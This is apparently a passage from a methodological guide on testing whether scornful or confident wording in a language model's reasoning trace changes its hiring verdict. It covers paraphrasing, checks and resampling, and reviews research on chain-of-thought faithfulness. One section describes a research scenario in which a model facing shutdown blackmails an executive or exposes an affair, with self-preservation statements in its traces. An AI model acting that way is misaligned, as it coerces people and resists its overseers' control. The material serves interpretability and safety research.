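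Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, divides a propositional attitude, such as a belief or a desire, into a proposition and a relation that someone has to it. A system in which "Australians are unsuccessful" is active might be treating it as a goal, a belief or a supposition, and would act very differently in each case, so knowing the proposition is not enough to understand the system. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers suggests using generalized attitudes that do not require a mind. For example, most people would accept that a thermostat, in a thin sense, represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70.

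On many theories, what an internal state represents depends on what it reliably varies with and how the system uses it. A state that becomes active when landlords behave badly, and that pushes the system toward deciding against them, could count as disapproval in the generalized sense. Rewriting a reasoning step and checking whether the verdict changes gives only a little evidence about use, because the edit changes the words and not the state that produced them.

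Traces are often unfaithful and are likely to leave out attitudes that matter, so all this is still necessary even though traces already come in sentences and Chalmers calls them "pre-interpreted" in a sense. Discussing an internal feature that researchers had labeled "sycophancy," Chalmers makes the related point that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. By the same reasoning, a model might write scornfully about this landlord because its training text about landlords was scornful, even if it has no attitude toward him or her, and the scorn could still change the verdict.

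### Rewriting rules by word class

| Word class | Can the attitude be separated? | Rewriting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expressives: "damn", "alas" | Yes, on nearly every theory | Delete the word. In reports of someone else's view, first decide whose attitude it is. |
| Loaded terms: "cur", "scheme" | Partly, because the word often describes something as well | Use a neutral word and state any description that it leaves out, such as secrecy. |
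| Thin moral words: "wrong", "good" | Not safely when another step reasons from them | Keep the word if it supplies a premise. |
| Thick terms: "cruel", "lewd" | Disputed: McDowell doubts it, Väyrynen puts the evaluation outside the meaning | State the facts of the particular case, and keep the word if a rule depends on it. |
| Parenthetical hedges: "I think", "I suppose" | Yes, but the bare statement is stronger | State the reason for doubt. Do not just delete the hedge. |
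| "Might" | Disputed: it may describe evidence or express uncertainty | Keep the possibility open. If the rewritten step mentions evidence, name whose. |
| Approximators: "roughly", "sort of" | No, they are part of the content | Keep them. |
| Boosters: "clearly" | Usually | Delete the word unless it claims that the evidence settles the question. |

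## Writing and checking a stance-free version

To write a neutral paraphrase, a researcher splits the trace into steps, tags the words that carry stance, lists what each step asserts, writes a new sentence from that list, and checks the sentence against the original. Suppose the model that screened Dana's application wrote these three steps:

1. Dana shamelessly hid a previous job, which is clearly damning.
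2. Perhaps the damn job ended badly, since it lasted six weeks.
3. Leaving it out was dishonest, and the guidelines say to reject dishonest applicants.

The first two have reasonable neutral versions. The third does not.

### Tagging with a word list

A program can split a trace at the end of each sentence. It should keep a claim and its reason together, as in step 2, because a rewriter who sees only "Perhaps the damn job ended badly" can't tell what the guess is based on.

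The quickest way to tag the steps is to search them for words on a list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) includes such a list and the rules for using it. The researchers gave four models 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. Each model returned a verdict and a one-paragraph explanation. The researchers then altered the posts, collected new verdicts, and measured whether the explanations sounded more or less confident than before.

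Their hedges are "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain" and all forms of "seem" and "appear". Their boosters are "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely". The score for a text is

net stance = 100 × (boosters − hedges) / words,

so a positive score means confident language and a negative score means tentative language. The program skips a listed word if "not", "no", "never" or a similar word occurs among the three words before it, which keeps "not clearly" from counting as confident.

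This filter makes mistakes in both directions. In "I do not think that Dana definitely lied", "not" comes four words before "definitely", so the program counts a booster in a sentence that expresses doubt. In "Dana had no excuse and clearly knew it", "no" comes three words before "clearly", so the program skips a real booster.

The three steps about Dana score zero because "clearly" and "perhaps" cancel out. The score measures only confidence, and wording can express contempt without expressing confidence or doubt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also compiled a list of 28 harsh moral terms, which includes "selfish", "petty", "cruel" and "wrong", but not "shamelessly", "hid", "damning", "damn" or "dishonest".

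Some words on the lists would produce false alarms in a hiring trace. The program ignores capitalization, so it counts the month "May" as a hedge. It counts "petty" in "petty cash" and "control" in "quality control" as harsh moral terms. It also counts "harmless", because it matches any word that begins with "harm".

A word list made for one kind of text may not suit another. The researchers considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but found no hedges in the 200 examples they read. About two thirds were plain assertions such as "Your reaction is reasonable." Anyone tagging hiring traces would need to check hiring vocabulary in the same way.

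In the same study, the reasoning model QwQ-32B used 3.91 hedges per 100 words, or about 14 to tag in a trace of average length. Many of these hedges probably expressed little doubt. QwQ-32B hedged more than the other two models whose traces the researchers could read, but it was also the most likely to lean toward a verdict early. Only 14% of its traces contained a recheck serious enough that it might have changed the outcome, compared with 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

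A word list is therefore only a first pass, and a person or a language model has to find the rest. Models did poorly on a similar task in 2024. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three models could tell biased sentences from neutral ones on Wikipedia. Half the sentences were biased, so guessing would give 50%, and the best combination of model and prompt reached 64%. The models seemed to rely on obvious signs such as highly subjective adjectives. They also had different thresholds. Without examples to guide it, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium erred toward calling them neutral. Newer models are probably better, but a researcher should still have two taggers work separately and check where they disagree.

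### Writing from a list of propositions

Listing a step's propositions before paraphrasing it makes the researcher decide which claims the paraphrase must keep. Deleting the tagged words and fixing the grammar works for "damn", but doing the same with "hid" can easily lose the claim that Dana acted on purpose.

| Original step | What it asserts | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Dana shamelessly hid a previous job, which is clearly damning. | Dana had a previous job. The application does not list it. Dana left it out on purpose. | Dana deliberately did not list a previous job. |
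| Perhaps the damn job ended badly, since it lasted six weeks. | The job lasted six weeks. This is a reason to think that it may have ended badly. | The job lasted six weeks, so it may have ended badly. |
| Leaving it out was dishonest, and the guidelines say to reject dishonest applicants. | Leaving the job out was dishonest. The guidelines say to reject dishonest applicants. | None that keeps both propositions. |

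Whether "damning" adds a proposition to the list for step 1 depends on the rest of the trace. Here the guidelines in step 3 connect the omission to the rejection, so the rewriter can drop "damning". Without step 3, "damning" might be the only link between the omission and the rejection, and the rewriter would have to keep it.

The neutral version of step 2 keeps a hedge because the claim would be stronger without it. Replacing "ended badly" with something more concrete, such as "Dana was fired", would add a fact.

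Step 3 is hard to rewrite because "dishonest" is a thick term, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, and the guidelines use it too. "Leaving it out was deliberate" is neutral, but people deliberately leave out jobs they consider irrelevant, and the guidelines do not tell the model to reject them. "Leaving it out was meant to mislead the company" is closer, but it adds a motive that the model may not have had in mind. Changing the word in both halves of the sentence would misquote the guidelines, which are in the model's instructions. The best option is to leave step 3 unchanged, record that it still contains an evaluative word, and report the results with and without such traces.

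The person who makes the list needs to see the whole trace to judge cases like "damning". The person or model that writes the new sentences should see only the list, without the question or the verdict. A rewriter who knows that the model rejected Dana may choose words that make rejection sound more or less reasonable, perhaps without noticing. Lanham and colleagues kept the question from their paraphrasing model for a similar reason. The drawback is that writing a sentence from the list usually changes more words than simply deleting some would, and the control paraphrase has to change as many.

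### How well models neutralize text

Someone with thousands of traces will want a language model to rewrite them. The best evidence on how well models neutralize text comes from Wikipedia, which requires a neutral point of view and keeps a public record of its editors' corrections.

Early work focused on sentences in which a single word caused the bias. As Ashkinaze and colleagues recount, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky found in 2013 that people identified the biased word only 37% of the time, and their program did so 34% of the time. In 2020 Pryzant and colleagues built a collection of biased and corrected sentences from 423,823 revisions. They trained a model on this collection, and its corrections matched the human editors' 46% of the time.

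Ashkinaze and colleagues then gave GPT-4 sentences from this collection, not only those with a single biased word. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that editors had removed. But while the editors mostly deleted words, GPT-4 added more than it deleted and often corrected grammar, although the prompt had asked for minimal changes. Readers who did not know which version was which rated GPT-4's as more neutral than the editor's 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. The extra edits are a fault in a paraphrase test, even if they might improve an encyclopedia, because any of them could be the reason a verdict changed.

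More recent models have the opposite problem unless they get detailed guidance. In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) collected 107 sentences whose neutrality Wikipedia editors had disputed, and asked models to fix each one. Another model judged whether the rewrite had removed the problem and rated from 1 to 5 how well it had preserved the content.

| Model and guidance | Problems fixed | Content preserved (out of 5) |
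|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, no policy text | 32.7% | 4.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4, the rules that apply to the sentence | 68.2% | 4.13 |
| Qwen3-30B, no policy text | 6.5% | 4.94 |
| Qwen3-30B, the rules that apply to the sentence | 64.5% | 3.70 |

With no policy text, Qwen3-30B preserved the content almost perfectly but removed almost none of the bias, presumably because it hardly changed the sentences. A high score for preserving content is therefore not enough without evidence that the stance is gone. Both models removed more bias when given the relevant rules, but also lost more content. Two people who rated 40 of the cases ranked the main methods in the same order as the judging model.

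Wikipedia's idea of neutrality also differs from the one the test needs. An editor can often fix a disputed description by attributing it to someone, as in "critics describe the group as extremist". If a rewriter did this to Dana's trace, "damning" might become "some recruiters would consider this damning", which adds a claim about recruiters. The rewriting prompt should forbid such attributions. It could also include a word limit and the instruction to "make as few changes as possible", both of which appear in a prompt from *TSM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text on Wikipedia.

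Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how neutral rewriting affected four models' verdicts on Reddit posts. When they had Gemini 2.5 Flash retell each post in the third person, "using clear and neutral language", the verdicts changed in 27.3% of cases. Trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5%, which is within the models' ordinary variation. When each model judged the unaltered posts three times, its verdicts differed on 4 to 13% of them, depending on the model.

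Neutral language may not account for the whole difference, because the retelling also replaced "I" with "the main person" and removed every reference to the forum. The models also chose from different answers, such as "Main_At_Fault" instead of "YTA", the forum's abbreviation for "You're the Asshole". Any of these changes could have affected the verdicts, which is a good reason to change one thing at a time. The researchers changed only the question and did not edit the models' reasoning.

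### Changing tone in arguments and reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) changed only the confidence of the wording. They took reasoning chains that led to a moral judgment about a picture and a short description, and swapped words to make three versions of each chain. The hedged version had words such as "might", "perhaps" and "seems", the neutral version had "likely" and "suggests", and the confident version had "definitely", "obvious" and "without doubt".

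The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens on average, and the researchers confirmed that the tone had changed as planned by counting hedges and boosters. These checks don't establish that tone was isolated from content, though the researchers concluded that it was. "Dana might have lied" and "Dana definitely lied" are almost equally long, but the second makes a much stronger claim. It is also unclear what counts as neutral on this scale, because Park and colleagues treat "likely" as neutral, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat it as a hedge.

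In the experiment, each of 800 human participants read one chain and said whether it contained an error. They reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, but their agreement with the final judgment hardly varied with tone.

In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models to add emotion to short fallacious arguments in four ways. Annotators checked whether the rewritten arguments kept the original claim, evidence and reasoning.

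| Way of adding emotion | Average words added | Reasoning survived |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded words | 4.5 | 87% |
| Vivid language | 8.6 | 74% |
| An image in an extra sentence | 19.8 | 99% |
| A story in an extra sentence | 24.5 | 94% |

Adding sentences left the original argument almost unchanged. Replacing words changed less of the text but was more likely to change the argument. In one example of loaded wording, a model wrote that being overweight leads to a "heartbreakingly" shortened lifespan, which adds feeling without changing the claim. In another, it changed "People who don't like K-pop are racist" to "People who hate K-pop are racist." The new claim covers fewer people, since many people who don't like K-pop don't hate it.

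The 87% figure for loaded words is the most relevant because a neutral paraphrase has to replace words, but it comes from a small sample. It also measures adding emotion to a complete claim, while a model writing a neutral paraphrase has to remove emotion and work out what the claim was. In the main experiment, which left out vivid language, the loaded wording also made people worse at recognizing which fallacy an argument contained. Their score fell from 0.563 with the original arguments to 0.473, on a scale from 0 to 1.

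Allowing only one kind of edit at a time can limit accidental changes. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, took this approach to rewording questions from a test of social bias. They started from an existing list of 25 ways to paraphrase a sentence. In one trial they instructed a model to change only prepositions, and in another to put the text into African American English. People then labeled each result as correct or as having one of three faults: an additional change, a loss of meaning, or unnatural phrasing.

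DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o got between 82 and 89% right, after the researchers excluded texts that the models returned unchanged. The researchers dropped a smaller model, Mistral-7B, because it kept adding synonyms regardless of the instructions. For traces, the same approach would mean one pass to delete expressives, a second to replace loaded terms and a third to deal with boosters, so that if a meaning changed, the researcher would know which pass had changed it.

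### Checking the result

A program can do the simplest checks. Every name, number and date in the original step should appear in the new one, and so should every "not", "if" and "because" unless someone has approved the change. The program can also confirm that the tagged words are gone, except any the researcher decided to keep.

Automatic measures of similarity are much less useful. The preposition edits in Chataigner and colleagues had median similarity scores of about 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure, though people rejected more than a tenth of them. A program would also rate "Dana deliberately did not list a previous job" and "Dana did not list a previous job" as very similar. The researchers also wrote rules to flag rewrites that changed the wrong kind of word, but these caught only 14 of the 30 faulty rewrites. Most of the ones they missed were unnatural or had changed the meaning.

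Entailment is a better test. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The original step should entail the neutral version, and the neutral version should entail every proposition on the list. Otherwise the rewriter has added or lost something. The paraphrase "Dana did not list a previous job" passes the first check, because the original sentence about Dana entails it, but fails the second, because it doesn't entail that Dana acted on purpose.

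The second check has to use the list, not the original sentence. "Dana deliberately did not list a previous job" does not entail that Dana was shameless, so a program that compared the two sentences would probably reject every successful paraphrase. But if the person who made the list overlooked Dana's intent, the bad paraphrase passes both checks. A second person should make a list independently, at least for a sample of the steps.

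Losing content is the most worrying mistake, because readers and models are both bad at noticing omissions. Park and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into some of their reasoning chains and asked six models to find them. The models caught 70 to 94% of contradictions but only 30 to 68% of omissions. People caught 39% of omissions. One model found 31% of the omissions when the researchers asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, and 79% when they first defined the possible errors, with no increase in false alarms. Telling it to look specifically for missing premises raised the figure to 90%, but it then also flagged half of the unaltered chains.

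These models had no undamaged version to compare with. Someone checking a paraphrase has the original step and the list, which should make the task easier. Park and colleagues also used an automatic measure that compares a damaged chain with the clean one, and its score for missing steps rose sharply when they removed a premise. A missing "deliberately" is a smaller gap than a missing premise, so the checker should check each proposition on the list separately.

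People should also rate a sample of the paraphrases for both meaning and stance. Meaning seems to be easier to rate. The annotators in Chen and colleagues disagreed on only 2 of 20 arguments about whether the reasoning had survived, but ratings of emotional appeal correlated at just 0.2 between raters. Stance therefore needs more raters, and it may help to show them two versions and ask which writer seems more hostile to Dana. Some of the pairs should include the stance-preserving control. If raters find a well-written control as neutral as the neutral version, they are probably responding to the quality of the writing, as the readers of GPT-4's Wikipedia edits may have done.

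Raters can agree that a rewrite preserves the main content but disagree about whether it changed anything else. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva, and both judged that every one preserved the central conflict. Asked whether each rewrite had also changed something it shouldn't have, one reviewer answered yes for 19 posts and the other for 8, and they agreed about as often as chance would predict. A paraphrase test depends on that second question, so the raters need the list of propositions and examples of small changes that count.

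When a paraphrase fails a check, the rewriter can try again. Park and colleagues used this method to insert errors into reasoning chains. A model checked each edit for the intended error and for any others, and a failed edit went back for another attempt. Two people then reviewed 120 of the edited chains and found the intended error in 95.8% and an unintended one in 3.3%.

Some steps will fail every time, and the researcher should report how many. Steps like the one that calls Dana dishonest will fail more often than steps that contain only "clearly" or "damn". If the researcher drops the failed steps, the test will cover mostly the mildest evaluative language, and a finding that tone has little effect may not apply to stronger language.

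## Putting rewritten steps back into the trace

Forcing a verdict right after the rewritten trace and letting the model finish the reasoning measure different things. Either method can produce an effect unrelated to tone or hide one that is related to it.

### Forcing an answer or letting the model continue

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide a model's work into two stages with a standard rule of probability:

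P(A, R | Q) = P(A | Q, R) P(R | Q)

Q is the question, R is the trace and A is the answer. In Dana's case, P(R | Q) is the probability that the model writes this trace after reading the application. P(A | Q, R) is the probability that it rejects Dana given the application and the trace.

In a forced-answer test, the researcher supplies the whole trace, adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and reads off the probabilities of "reject" and "interview". Scalena and colleagues used this phrase for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Because the researcher chooses the trace, the test measures only P(A | Q, R), not P(R | Q). It shows how the wording of a finished trace affects the verdict that comes immediately after it.

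In a continuation test, the researcher supplies only R₁, the trace up to and including the rewritten step, and the model writes the rest, R₂. The probability of a verdict is then a sum over everything the model might write:

P(A | Q, R₁) = Σ P(A | Q, R₁, R₂) P(R₂ | Q, R₁)

A change of wording can now affect the verdict by changing what the model writes next. Suppose the model sometimes goes on to guess that Dana's missing job ended badly. It makes this guess in 70% of runs after "Dana shamelessly hid a previous job" and in 40% after the neutral version. With either version, it rejects Dana 90% of the time when it makes the guess and 60% of the time when it doesn't. The probability of rejection is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81 with the original and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72 with the neutral version. A forced-answer test that kept the rest of the trace the same would show no difference.

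The continuation test is closer to how a company uses the model, but it takes far more computation because the researcher has to run the model many times. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether hints placed inside the reasoning of three open models changed their responses, and it required 45,000 responses for 50 queries.

### Traces that state their own conclusion

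Many traces end with a line such as "So I recommend rejecting Dana." If the model repeats that line in a forced-answer test, rewriting the earlier steps will seem to make no difference.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how badly such a line can distort an experiment. Garcia used worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, which typically end with a sentence like "The answer is 24", put errors into the first, middle or final third of each, and asked small open models for the answer. With Qwen 2.5-3B, errors in the first or middle third did not reduce accuracy, but errors in the final third cut it from 97% to 21%. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a filler phrase and left the reasoning alone, errors in the final third cut accuracy only from 96% to 92%. Most of the original drop had therefore come from damaging the answer line rather than the last steps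 of the reasoning.

In a more direct test, Garcia kept all the reasoning correct and changed only the last line to give a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 97% to 28%, and it repeated the wrong answer 63% of the time. When the reasoning was its own, it repeated the wrong answer 69% of the time. In a related experiment, bad reasoning with a correct last line still left accuracy at 95%. The effect isn't limited to arithmetic. The model also followed the wrong last line 76% of the time on 150 commonsense questions with answers in words.

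Larger models generally followed the wrong line less often. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it every time and Mistral-7B 98% of the time, compared with 48% for Qwen3-14B, 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B, the largest model Garcia tested. The best commercial models may therefore almost never do so, but a researcher who needs raw traces will often be using an open model small enough to have the problem.

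Garcia also stopped Qwen 2.5-3B partway through writing its own solutions and asked for the answer. The model was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after a complete solution. It needed the steps to reach an answer, even though a wrong last line could later override them. A forced-answer test on a finished trace can miss the influence of these steps, so a continuation test is worth running too.

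Garcia recommends three checks for any study that damages reasoning to see what matters:

1. Compare accuracy with the reasoning to accuracy with the question alone. If the difference is not statistically significant, the model may be ignoring the reasoning.
2. Record where the reasoning states the final answer.
3. Damage the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

These comparisons need some adaptation for verdicts. There may be no correct answer to whether Dana deserves an interview, so the first comparison has to use the probability of rejection instead of accuracy. For the third, the researcher can rewrite one evaluative step at a time at different points in the trace.

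The second check requires deciding what to remove. "So I recommend rejecting Dana" should go, from both the original trace and the rewritten one. "The guidelines say to reject dishonest applicants" should stay because it is a premise, even though it points firmly toward rejection. A verdict can also appear early in a trace, as in "I'm leaning toward rejecting Dana". Wan and colleagues removed the last concluding sentence from the reasoning, then compared reasoning that still had an explicitly conclusive step with reasoning that didn't. Mistral-7B's answer agreed with the reasoning about 96% of the time with such a step and about 82% without one. Models also wrote more conclusive steps on questions they were already sure about, so the steps may not explain the whole difference. It is still safest to remove early verdicts too.

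Nothing should replace steps removed from the trace. Garcia's first filler phrase, "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", led Qwen 2.5-7B to put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers.

### Verdicts that do not depend on the trace

A model may also reach its verdict from the application alone, and then rewriting the trace would change nothing.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, tried to measure this from the inside. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, with and without written reasoning. They then took the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, and replaced those at the reasoning tokens with activations from the run without reasoning. Let D_r be the resulting fall in the log-probability of a fixed answer, and D_c the fall when they made the same replacement at an equal number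 of random tokens outside the reasoning. They counted any rise as zero. Their score for how much the answer depends on the reasoning is

CMI = max(0, D_r − D_c) / (D_r + D_c),

where CMI stands for "CoT-mediated influence" and a tiny constant prevents division by zero. If replacing the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 3 and the random replacement lowers it by 1, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the reasoning tokens mattered no more than random ones.

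The experiment used eight prompts. Both factual questions scored 0, the three arithmetic problems scored 0, 0.08 and 0.125, and the three logic problems scored 0, 0.367 and 0.564. These scores average 0.14, though the text of the paper gives a mean of 0.166. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models frequently bypass their reasoning, but eight prompts and such a small model are weak evidence for that. Even with the reasoning intact, the model gave the answers they tracked probabilities below 1 in 200,000. A low average can also hide a strong local effect. In two of the arithmetic problems, replacing the activations in certain layers of the model produced the maximum score of 1. The experiment makes it plausible that dependence on reasoning varies a lot between tasks, so a researcher should check it for each task and model.

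The simplest check is a no-trace control, in which the researcher asks the model for a verdict without the reasoning. If the probability of rejecting Dana is 0.30 without the trace and 0.80 with it, the trace affects the verdict. If it is 0.80 both times, the model might be ignoring the trace, or the trace might support the verdict the model would have given anyway. To find out which, the researcher can substitute a trace that argues for interviewing Dana. If the verdict still doesn't change, there is little point in testing the trace's tone.

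Wan and colleagues ran a similar test. They picked questions on which a model's immediate answer disagreed with reasoning written by another model, and checked whether the first model adopted the other's conclusion. They measured the strength of the immediate answer by its entropy, scaled so that 1 means complete uncertainty. With two options, a probability of 0.5 gives 1 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.47. On common sense questions, Mistral-7B adopted the other model's conclusion 83% of the time when its own answer was weak and 51% of the time when it was strong. On questions about social situations, the figures were 70% and 38%.

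A test on applicants whom the model would reject even without a reasoning trace may find no effect of tone, while the same test on borderline applicants finds a large one. If an auditor sets aside traces that barely change the model's confidence, as Scalena and colleagues did, the results won't cover the applicants left out. It is better to keep every case and report results separately for strong and weak verdicts, as measured without a trace.

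An answer can also depend only partly on the trace. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), models from four families wrote an intermediate structure before their final answer. Editing that structure affected their predictions, but they did not reliably revise the answer to match the edit. Some influences bypass the trace entirely. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses causal mediation analysis to separate a hint's effect through the trace from its direct effect on the answer. A neutral paraphrase tests only the effect through the trace. If the application contains a reference that calls Dana "shameless", that word can still affect the verdict after the researcher has removed all scorn from the reasoning.

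### Edits that look foreign

Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Sentences that a researcher writes or takes from a different trace are usually off-policy.

The researchers compared the two kinds of edit in a scenario where a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns from the emails that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it sometimes responds by blackmailing the executive or exposing the affair. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as "But is that ethical?" They wrote some by hand and took others from other models' traces or from the same model's traces in other runs. For the on-policy version, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

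Handwritten and transplanted sentences had almost no effect on the final decision. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail. The researchers checked the 128 characters on either side of each insertion for signs that the model had reacted to it. The table gives the share of insertions the model did not react to, along with results for a set of mathematics problems.

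| Source of the sentence | Ignored: blackmail | Ignored: whistleblowing | Ignored: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, other run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In mathematics the pattern reversed, and the model ignored resampled sentences most often. So off-policy text doesn't always have a weaker effect, but hiring is more like the email scenario than mathematics.

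The stronger effect of resampled sentences must come from their wording, since an identical sentence would have the same effect whoever wrote it. Resampled sentences tend to respond to what has just been said. For example, the resampled "However, that's speculative" followed a far-fetched idea about getting hold of a passcode, while a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere. Probability alone does not seem to explain the stronger effect, because off-policy sentences remained weaker even when an agent chose them with access to the model's token probabilities. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in content, which a good neutral paraphrase would avoid because it makes the same claims as the sentence it replaces.

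Unfamiliar text could also change a verdict by making the model less certain in general. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of chat models' next-token predictions, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are possible. Entropy was three to four times lower on the models' own output than on other text. The gap was smaller when they compared different models' answers to the same prompts. It was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms) for models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero for models with about 2 billion. When they added a single token to a prompt, the model's uncertainty about the next token rose roughly in proportion to how surprising the added token was.

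Suppose, then, that an awkward neutral sentence makes the model less sure of everything, and the probability of rejecting Dana slips from 0.80 to 0.74. The researcher could easily mistake this for an effect of removing the scorn. The stance-preserving control guards against the mistake only if it is about as surprising to the model as the neutral version. The researcher can check by adding up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of each sentence. (G. and Lindsey did not measure verdicts, so the size of any such slip is unknown.)

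A model might also recognize that someone has tampered with its reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.2. They altered half of the traces, in ways that ranged from inserting one irrelevant step to replacing the whole trace with another model's. When the prompt warned the models that someone might have changed their reasoning, they usually did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. They were about as good at spotting changes in other models' traces as in their own, which suggests that they were noticing oddities rather than recognizing their own style.

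In a harder task, the models were told that exactly one step was a paraphrase and had to find it. They picked the right step only a few percent of the time on a set of general-knowledge questions. By comparison, they located an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. This is the most reassuring result for a neutral paraphrase because it shows that a single reworded sentence that fits its surroundings is very hard for these models to find.

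Commercial models may be better at detecting altered reasoning. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about harmless preferences, such as between independent and blockbuster games, and supplied partial reasoning that favored the option the model normally rejects. When the researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether any of its earlier text had come from elsewhere, it identified about 35% of the altered reasoning with no false alarms, and up to 95% with more detailed prompting. It returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases, and in about half of those it did not identify the tampering. The interface did not allow edits to the real reasoning, so the researchers put the altered reasoning in the visible reply, inside tags that marked it as thinking.

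When the researchers had another model rephrase the reasoning, Anthropic's models became much more likely to identify it as foreign, but there was little consistent effect on whether they went back to their usual answer. That depended mainly on whether the reasoning went against their preference. A neutral paraphrase of Dana's trace contains no argument for the opposite verdict, so a model that noticed the change might well continue from it anyway. When the researchers only asked models to continue an altered conversation, hardly any mentioned the alteration.

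Formatting can reveal an edit. In one experiment, software had left hidden tags in some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the text was not its own. An edited trace should have exactly the same spacing, line breaks and markers as the original.

### When the stance comes back

In a continuation test, the model can use scornful language again in the sentence after the edit. The verdict may then stay the same even if scorn affects verdicts.

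Macar and colleagues have a measure of how stubbornly an idea returns. They remove a sentence S and have the model write the rest of the trace again. A separate program turns each sentence into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors indicates how similar the sentences are in meaning. If some new sentence is similar enough to S, they go to that sentence, remove it and resample from there. Writing m_r for the highest similarity to S in round r, and τ for the threshold,

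resilience(S) = the smallest k ≥ 0 for which m_(k+1) ≤ τ,

up to a maximum number of rounds K. They set τ to the median similarity. An idea that does not come back after the first removal has a resilience of 0, and one that comes back three times and then disappears has a resilience of 3. Statements about self-preservation in the blackmail traces disappeared soonest, after about one to four rounds.

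They then measure how much the verdict changes when the idea is absent from the whole remainder of the trace:

importance++(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | nothing similar to S from that point on) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of verdicts with the sentence present, and p(A′ | …) is the distribution without it. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions p and q are the same and grows as they become more different. It doesn't show whether the probability of a verdict rose or fell. If the probability of rejecting Dana starts at 0.80, a fall to 0.70 and a rise to 0.89 both give a divergence of about 0.03. For a choice between two verdicts, the difference in probability is more informative, and Macar and colleagues used it in their hiring experiment.

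Their similarity measure would not work for measuring stance. "Dana shamelessly hid a previous job" and "Dana deliberately did not list a previous job" are close in meaning, so the program would probably count the neutral sentence as a return of the original. The researcher can keep the procedure but replace the similarity score with the method already used to tag evaluative wording. Resilience would then be the number of rounds before the model finishes its reasoning without expressing contempt for Dana.

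Looking only at continuations in which the stance does not return can also bias the result. Suppose the model rejects Dana in 50 of the 100 continuations without contempt and in 170 of the 200 with it. The runs without contempt may be the ones in which the model happens to mention that the form covers only recent jobs. That fact could explain both the milder tone and the lower rejection rate, and keeping only those runs would attribute its effect to the tone. The result for all continuations avoids this bias but will understate the effect of tone if the contempt keeps returning, so both figures are worth reporting.

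### A recommended procedure

1. Ask for the verdict without a trace, many times if the answers vary, and record how strongly the model favors it.

2. Remove explicit statements of the verdict from the trace. Make the same cuts in every version and leave the formatting alone.

3. Go to the first evaluative step, keep everything before it, and have the model generate possible next sentences. Accept the first one that makes all the claims on the step's list of propositions and expresses no stance. For Dana, "Dana left a previous job off the application on purpose" would pass. Find the stance-preserving control in the same way, and compare the probabilities of the two sentences.

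4. If no sentence passes after a set number of attempts, use a written paraphrase and label it as off-policy.

5. Force an answer after the complete trace, with all the other steps unchanged. Then cut each version after the rewritten step and let the model continue.

6. Tag the continuations for returning stance. Report the verdicts from all of them first, and only then the verdicts from resampling until the stance is gone.

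7. Repeat for evaluative steps elsewhere in the trace, then rewrite all of them together. For the combined version, work from beginning to end, because each new sentence affects what the model would plausibly write next.

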